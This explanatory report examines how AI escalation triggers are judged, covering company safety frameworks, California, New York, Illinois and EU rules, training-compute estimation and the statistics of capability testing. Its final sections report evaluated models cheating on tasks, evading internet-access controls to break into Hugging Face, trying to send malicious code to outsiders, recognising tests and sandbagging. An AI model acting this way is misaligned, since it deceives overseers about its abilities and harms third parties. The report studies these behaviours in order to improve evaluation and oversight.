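# The information needed to judge whether an AI escalation trigger has been met

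## Escalation triggers and the people who judge them

An escalation trigger is a condition that, once someone judges it to hold, obliges someone to act, for instance by adding safeguards to an AI model, pausing work on it or notifying an authority. AI companies write such triggers into their published safety policies, and California and the European Union now have laws that build on those policies. For example, at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, an automated system monitors the company's more capable models while they train and take tests. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives them 30 minutes to determine whether the alarm is false. If they cannot show conclusively that it is, the company expects them to pause the activity.

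To judge whether this trigger has been met, the people on duty need a record of what the model did and need to know what it had permission to do. The procedure also specifies in advance that the work stops if they do not find out in time. Most triggers leave more unspecified.

The *threshold* is the level of capability, computing power, risk or harm at which a trigger applies. Often nobody can observe it directly. A company will not have a novice try to make a biological weapon with its model's help, so it tests the model and treats the score as an *indicator*, a measurable stand-in for the threshold. In the OpenAI procedure, the threshold is a real breach and the indicator is the monitor's alert. The staff on duty have half an hour to judge whether the alert reflects a real breach.

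Many indicators can help only in *ruling out* a threshold, which means showing with enough confidence that a model has not reached it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that some tests can help in this way, but that a model that passes them has not necessarily reached the threshold. For example, a model that fails a test of basic laboratory knowledge probably cannot guide a weapons project, but a model that passes may or may not be able to.

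Escalation triggers generally take the form of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a given threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. The idea dates from 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped to develop it. One of the people who worked on it with METR recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the purpose was to give companies a reason to hurry with a safeguard once they had declared a capability unsafe without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It pairs a measurement of the risk with a measurement of how well the safeguards work. When the first reaches its threshold, the second must reach its own, and if it cannot, the company pauses development or deployment until it can. Judging whether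 a developer must stop therefore usually requires evidence about both the model's abilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

### The frameworks and laws that apply now

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has partly moved away from that design. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research. Earlier editions attached a list of required controls to each level. The current one instead calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report discussing whether it has crossed a threshold.

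OpenAI uses two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines High and Critical levels of capability. OpenAI was still rating new models by this framework in September 2026, though it had said in August that it would revise it. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the EU, and sorts most risks into three tiers.

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels cover lesser but still significant risks. Each critical level has a lower "alert threshold", meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company must assess how close it is to the critical level and draw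 up a response plan. If the company judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a summary by TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues add that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

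Two similar state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require them.

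Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must submit a framework that meets set criteria to the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

### Four kinds of trigger

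The simplest trigger is the size of a training run. SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers the law covers. A model above that threshold is not necessarily dangerous.

Capability triggers concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the company's definition of its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human intervention, it can discover and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches the level if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

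Other triggers depend on the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bars deployment without further mitigation when "residual risks associated with the model exceed acceptable risk levels". The harms it covers include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but its passage on accepting risk sets no numerical limit on the probability of such an incident. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company may consider what other publicly available models can do, on the reasoning that a new model adds little risk if equally capable ones are already available with few safeguards. Anyone applying that test needs to know about competitors' models as well as Google's own.

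Finally, a trigger can be an event or a harm. One example is OpenAI's pause rule, which applies unless staff can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive". Legal duties to report incidents are another. OpenAI may learn of an incident from its own monitoring or employees, or from users, regulators or the press. It then analyses whether the law requires a report, so the developer makes the first legal judgement.

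| Kind of trigger | Facts needed | Who normally holds them | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training run | Operations used in training; for some duties, annual revenue | The developer; a cloud provider may hold part | The developer, subject to checks by a state agency or the EU AI Office |
| Capability | Results of demanding tests, expert assessments, an account of how the capability could lead to harm | The developer; outside evaluators for the tests they ran | The developer's safety staff and leadership |
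| Risk after safeguards | The capability finding, the strength of the safeguards, the breadth of release, sometimes rivals' capabilities | The developer for its own models; rivals for theirs | The developer's leadership |
| Event or harm | Records of the model's actions and permissions; damage outside the company | The developer for the records; victims and others for the damage | The developer's duty staff, then those who handle legal reports |

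### Who makes the judgement

The first judge of any kind of trigger is usually the company that holds the data and wants to release the model. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after a few days of tests and expert assessment, it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Without waiting for proof, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It also said it would bring in government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

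By 1 September the evidence was stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later. OpenAI made both judgements, although they rested on different evidence.

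According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Each new model requires new determinations. In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, and found that the larger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, also met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to findings quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Adjacent levels can require different evidence. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capability.

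Anthropic's procedure names its decision-makers more precisely. Internal experts draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

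An outside evaluator can publish disagreement with Anthropic but cannot overrule it. External review is required when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information important to judging the risk. The Trust can request a review in other cases. A model counts as past the threshold only if Anthropic concludes that it is, so if Anthropic wrongly concluded that it wasn't, that mistake would not automatically get external review.

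Public authorities mostly get involved after the company has decided whether a trigger has been met. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the claims. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the Attorney General can sue over violations. The EU AI Office starts from the framework a developer has submitted. An official with the right figures could calculate training size as well as the company could. For the other three kinds of trigger, the official would also have to interpret the threshold's wording.

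### When the wording leaves the data open

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how a trigger's wording can change the evidence needed to judge it. When the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, one way to cross the threshold was for AI to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. An evaluator would need a long record of model performance to judge the first, and studies of how staff work with and without AI to judge the second. In April, the company chose the first meaning (Anthropic, 2026).

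The current text adds an example in which developers, in a normal year, use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' output would not necessarily produce a gain close to that, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress.

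By July, Anthropic had considered another case, in which AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. Proof that AI tools help a great deal is therefore not enough to meet the "dramatic acceleration" test. The judge must find an observed or expected doubling of overall progress against a baseline that includes the fastest sustained pace over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions to the research. There must also be a plausible case that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration. A separate test asks whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Under one reading in February, productivity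 surveys from across the company could have been enough for a usable answer, but they would not supply the main facts that the July text requires.

Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, before the rewrite, it had already written that ruling out its older AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's Critical definition also leaves a gap, because it does not specify how many critical systems count as "many". The evidence OpenAI described on 1 September centred on a browser and an operating system. Both are serious targets, and the finding is hard to fault as a precaution. But two readers could accept every result and still disagree about whether success against two kinds of software shows ability against "many" critical systems, or whether OpenAI should also have tested industrial controllers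 and banking software. The definition does not specify which further test would settle the disagreement.

More exact wording in a trigger can limit which data are relevant. In its middle tier for biological and chemical threats, OpenAI asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. An experiment whose control group uses today's internet, including its built-in chatbots, would not directly measure either difference.

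### What outsiders can predict

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the frameworks of 12 developers commit them to, using 65 weighted criteria that cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the process. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 51%, so known methods could close much of the shortfall. The exception is risk analysis, where even the best practices combined reached only 28%.

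All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development. The researchers found that such vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will decide, assess whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

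The percentages warrant some caution because Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they took their benchmark from industries with decades of practice.

The scores also date from 2025, before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, so they should not be applied to either. Anthropic's removal of fixed lists of controls would probably lower its score for specifying safeguards in advance, while its new provisions for outside review might partly offset this by raising its governance score. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary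 on Google's update, judges it an improvement that still depends on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

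## Training compute and revenue figures

The simplest trigger is the size of a training run, which is measured by counting the additions and multiplications a computer performs while training a model. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total is the model's *training compute*. This total and the company's revenue determine which models and developers the laws cover.

### Which models and developers the laws cover

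The EU has the lower threshold. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how companies should apply the rule and give 10^23 operations as a first test of whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

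The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, so a developer can come under the law before the model is finished. The $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties on "large" developers covers the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. Illinois uses the same two tests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

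New York originally identified large developers by how much they spent on computing. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the state replaced that test with the $500 million revenue figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company that only hosts other developers' models, or builds products on them, is not a frontier developer in New York.

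Revenue doesn't show how dangerous a model is. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test to SB 53, initially set at $100 million, to spare smaller startups. Revenue is easy to establish because it is in a company's accounts, and counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by placing its model in a small subsidiary. But a new developer with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a leading model and still have only the lighter duties. The test also lags, because a company whose revenue passes the current $500 million threshold in March does not become "large" until the following January. New York's spending test would have covered the well-funded startup, but an official applying it would have needed to know what the developer paid for computing, which companies usually keep secret.

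### What counts towards the total

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on narrower sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers may also use synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has written.

The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, which predates the governor's signature, counts compute from the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*). California also counts later fine-tuning and material modifications (Secure Privacy, *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*). The Illinois clause does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that generating it is preparation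 for the training run, and an official could disagree and treat it as part of the run.

The European guidelines are more detailed. Their general rule is that providers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. For example, if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on only the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100.

| Computing used for | European Commission guidelines | Illinois clause |
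|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | No mention |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Need not count | No mention |
| Training a larger model for the new one to imitate | Need not count | No mention |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | No mention |
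| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Need not count | No mention |

The exclusion for larger models matters because of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output of a large one. The small model may come close to the large one's abilities in some areas with far less training compute. The developer must count the compute used to generate any private training text, but not the much larger amount used to train the original model. New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to produce, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended definition has only the 10^26 test.

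Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a systemic-risk model that took 7.2 × 10^25 operations, that would be 2.4 × 10^25. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, the original developer's secrecy makes the trigger about seven times lower.

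The Illinois clause does not make clear whether a company that modifies another developer's model must add the original developer's computing to its own. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, avoided that question by setting a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded.

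### When a developer must notify the Commission

The European Commission expects EU providers to estimate a model's training compute before the main pretraining run begins. It reasons that a company must reserve the computing in advance and so can predict the total. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, in case later training takes it over the threshold.

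The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model and fine the provider. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

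### How to estimate training compute

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of pretraining compute:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six, which is the 6 in the formula. N includes only active parameters because some models use just a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

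Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, while one with 3.8 billion took 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model was trained on about 11 times as much text.

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters (4 × 10^11) on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10^13). The formula gives:

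6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

The model is well above the European threshold but below the American one. If reinforcement learning adds 40%, the total rises to about 1.01 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. That 40% can't be calculated from the formula, because a model writes many attempts at each task during reinforcement learning, and only the developer's records show how many.

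Synthetic data could also push the total past 10^26 operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of this size would use 3.2 × 10^25 operations to generate 40 trillion tokens. Adding those operations to the pretraining figure gives 1.04 × 10^26, even without any reinforcement learning. The state laws would then cover the developer only if "the original training run" includes generating the training data.

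An outsider has much less information. If an estimate of the pretraining figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true number lies between 3.6 × 10^25 and 1.44 × 10^26. The outsider cannot tell whether the model has crossed the American threshold, even before considering reinforcement learning, but can tell that it has crossed the European one, because the whole range is above 10^25.

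The filing in Brussels would not help with the American question either. The total of 1.01 × 10^26 rounds to 1.0 × 10^26 at two significant figures, which is exactly the threshold. With a 30% margin, the true figure could be between about 7.1 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26. An official would need the developer's training logs and an agreed list of what to count to settle a case this close.

The Commission accepts a second method, based on hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation, which is the share of that peak they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image model whose documentation reports 200,000 hours of chip time. At an assumed peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 operations. Utilisation is the least reliable input, and if it had been only 35%, the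 total would be 30% lower.

### What outsiders and cloud providers can see

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, can use the same two methods, but only with the inputs it can find. Developers used to publish more of these inputs. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported that the model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. From those figures, anyone could calculate that training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and details of its training data.

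When a developer releases a model's parameters for download, outsiders can at least count them. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's telecoms regulator, RTR, put the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the estimate implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. For closed models, outsiders may have to guess the parameter count from prices and speed, or the training compute from reports about a data centre, and each guess adds error.

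For many models, it is unclear whether they exceed even the much lower threshold of 10^23. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that, as of July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, which left nearly two in five of the candidates unresolved.

Published accounts of the American threshold contradict each other. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it describes as "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts "a handful" of models above it and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Crowell & Moring piece covers a newer law and was published later, which may explain part of the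 difference. But Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was within a factor of three of the threshold, so "several orders of magnitude" cannot be right.

A cloud company that rents out the chips could narrow the uncertainty. It knows how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, and it may be able to estimate from power use how heavily the customer used them. At the peak speed the Commission gives for Nvidia's H100 chip and 50% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 23 days, and a cloud provider would almost certainly notice a rental of that size.

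A cloud provider would not normally know what a customer used its chips for. The customer might have trained one model or five, run experiments that failed, or answered users' questions, and only some of this counts towards the legal total. A developer may also divide its training between several cloud companies or use its own data centres, so each provider sees only part of the run. Rental records are therefore most useful for showing that a model has not crossed the threshold. If all the chips a developer could use, running at full speed, could not have performed 10^26 operations in the time available, then no model it trained on them has crossed the threshold.

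### What training compute says about capability

Training compute has two advantages over a capability test. The developer can estimate it before the model exists, and the parties have little left to dispute once they agree on what to count. But it is less closely tied to danger. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and in its guidelines gives the example of a weather model that uses ten times the 10^23 FLOP threshold and still does not qualify as general-purpose.

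The connection between training compute and ability also weakens over time. Anthropic's policy gives an example of a normal year in which training methods become three times as efficient. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 operations to produce would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 a year after that. A developer could then build a model with the same ability using a ninth of the compute that meets the American threshold.

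Models can also perform better without further training by generating more reasoning before they answer. A model with 400 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 8 × 10^17 to write a million. The longer reasoning may solve problems that the shorter reasoning cannot, but neither changes the total training compute. An official who knew that total exactly would still not know what the model could do with a large compute budget at run time.

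Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this because they need the figure only to select models for closer scrutiny. The EU's rules fit that defence fairly well, since they allow for errors in both directions. A provider whose model is above 10^25 FLOP can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that it does not match the most advanced models. The provider must prove this without relying on its safeguards, and it keeps all its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

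A compute threshold used as a filter still has to be set at a sensible level, and the EU's is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) had said in February that a revision was tentatively scheduled for that year.

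It is unclear whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it as leading developers use more compute. But if the concern is a fixed ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, more efficient training is a reason to lower it. Raising the threshold would spare many ordinary models, but the AI Office would have to rely more on its power to designate dangerous models below it, and it would need evidence of what those models can do.

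The definitions in the three American state laws have no such fallback. They would not cover a developer whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations, even if tests showed that the model was more dangerous than models above the threshold.

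## What capability tests can establish

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes how developers usually test what a model can do. The least demanding method is to compare the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise it may test the model on a "bottleneck", a skill that experts believe an attacker would need but lack. The most demanding method is to simulate a large part of the attack, sometimes with volunteers who attempt it with and without the model.

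### From threshold to verdict

Suppose a developer's threshold is a model giving significant help to novices who want to make a biological weapon. Experts advise that novices would get stuck when an experiment failed and they couldn't tell why, so the developer chooses 200 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Virologists answer 50% of them correctly. The developer decides in advance to treat the skill as absent only if the model's true score is below 40%, which leaves room for users to get better results from the model than the developer's staff did.

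The next step is *elicitation*, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The staff try different prompts, give the model search tools and plenty of time to reason, and use a version that does not refuse questions about viruses. Then they score its answers.

Say the model gets 34%. Another set of 200 questions would have produced a slightly different score, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

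1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a developer sets 40% as the score that indicates a skill, and its model scores 34% on a 200-question test. The margin of error is about 6.6 percentage points, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 41%. That range includes 40%, so the result is undetermined. The same score on 400 questions would narrow the range to between 29% and 39%, and the developer could rule out the skill. A score of 60% would have shown that the model has it. The developer needs to set the 40% level before testing, because otherwise it could choose a level just above its model's score.

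When testing whether a model has a skill, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model takes over a hardened computer during a test, it can take over that computer. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have been held back by a bad prompt, a broken tool, too little time or a habit of refusing.

The developer then has to judge from the test result whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI's framework acknowledges that a model that passes such a test has not necessarily reached it. A failed test shows that the model is below the threshold only if the model lacks the skill and the attack depends on that skill. The Frontier Model Forum gives two reasons to doubt that the attack depends on it. A model that cannot come up with new biological threats may still help a weapons project in ways that nobody tested, and an attacker could combine two models with complementary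 strengths.

### How much a failure rules out

Suppose that a model attempts a hacking task 30 times and never succeeds. Its true success rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30, and setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 10%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. Low rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

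This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 30 used the same faulty prompt, they are closer to a single attempt, and another 300 with that prompt would add almost no information.

The bound also applies only under the test's conditions. To judge whether the model has the capability at all, someone needs to know how likely it seemed beforehand and how often the test is wrong. Suppose experts put the chance at 20% before the test, and 5% of models without the capability pass the test anyway. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability and 800 would not. The table compares a well-elicited test, which detects 90% of the capable models, with a weakly elicited one, which detects 50%.

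| | Test detects 90% | Test detects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that pass | 180 | 100 |
| Capable models that fail | 20 | 100 |
| Other models that pass | 40 | 40 |
| Other models that fail | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of the capability after a pass | 82% | 71% |
| Chance of the capability after a failure | 2.6% | 11.6% |

The 2.6% is 20 capable models out of the 780 that fail the test, and the 11.6%, under weak elicitation, is 100 out of 860. Weak elicitation therefore makes the chance that a failing model is capable more than four times as high, but it weakens a pass as evidence of capability much less. Whether 11.6% is low enough to go ahead depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

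A second failed test, equally weak but with errors independent of the first's, would reduce the 11.6% to about 6.5%. If both tests missed the capability for the same reason, the figure would hardly change. The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because checking the test requires a model already known to have the capability, and evaluators rarely have one.

### Elicitation and the version tested

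The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to try as hard as a realistic attacker would. That may mean removing a model's refusals or training it further in the skill they are testing. The Forum also suggests treating a result as valid only for a limited time, since people often find better prompts and tools soon after a model is released.

A test can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model runs out of tokens, even when the limit is large. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave eight models simulated hacking challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, reasoned at such length that it used up its limit of a million tokens in 153 of 200 runs. It tried to deliver malicious code to an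 outsider in 8% of runs, and the researchers think the rate could have been higher if the runs had lasted longer. The newer Opus 5 hit the limit in only 6 of 500 runs, so comparing the two models' scores directly would be misleading.

Evaluators can also test the wrong version of a model. Developers sometimes test a snapshot before training ends, then use automated measurements to check that later changes are small. In 2025 the Forum considered those measurements unreliable.

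A model's capabilities can change a lot under one product name. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that about a month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks for practising attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so an earlier conclusion that Mythos Preview could not do so would already have been out of date. A test with too few attempts can also miss a capability. A model with a 30% success rate will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time.

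To judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, evaluators need a version with as few restrictions as possible. They also need the version customers will use if the trigger depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails.

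### Saturated tests and cheating

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can then no longer show that any of them lacks the skill, or measure how far their abilities exceed what it tests. The developer has to find a harder test or treat the threshold as undetermined. AISI's two simulated networks became less useful in this way when the newer Mythos Preview completed both. The model completed Cooling Tower in only 3 of 10 attempts, so that network could still separate stronger models from weaker ones, but AISI could no longer use it to show that the model was unable to carry out such an attack.

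Cheating, by contrast, produces successes that do not show the intended skill. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an automated review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 found many cases of cheating. METR also found that models cheated even though they knew users would not want them to. In a separate experiment on real software tasks, an AI agent's code often passed every automated check but very rarely passed a manual review. That need not involve cheating, but the automated score still overstated the agent's ability.

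Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs and an evaluator finds cheating in 20 of those passes. The model's success rate is 60% if the evaluator accepts those 20 passes, 40% if the evaluator counts them as failures, and 50% (40 of 80) if the evaluator discards them. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software tasks, it also found that the result depended heavily on how it chose to detect and treat cheating.

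In the Bayesian example, if undetected cheating raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 20%, the chance that a model that passed has the capability would fall from 82% to 53%. A pass is therefore strong evidence only if someone has checked how the model achieved it. Sometimes the cheating itself reveals a dangerous ability, as when OpenAI's models got around the controls on their internet access during a cybersecurity test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

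### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that believes the people and computers in a test are simulated may do things that it would not do to real ones, in which case the test will overstate the danger. The model may also behave better than usual because it believes that someone is judging its conduct, and the test will then understate the danger.

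Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both beliefs in the models' *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. In the simulated hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other models in less than 10%. The researchers left Astra out of the main results of another experiment because its awareness made them unsure how to interpret its behaviour.

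A model's statement that its surroundings are simulated does not prove it would behave well in real ones. Models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. Evaluators can also cause this mistake. In four earlier incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

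A model that detects it is being tested can also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly. This is worse than ordinary measurement error because it only affects results for models that have the capability, which lowers the test's detection rate. Repeating the test does not help if the model sandbags every time.

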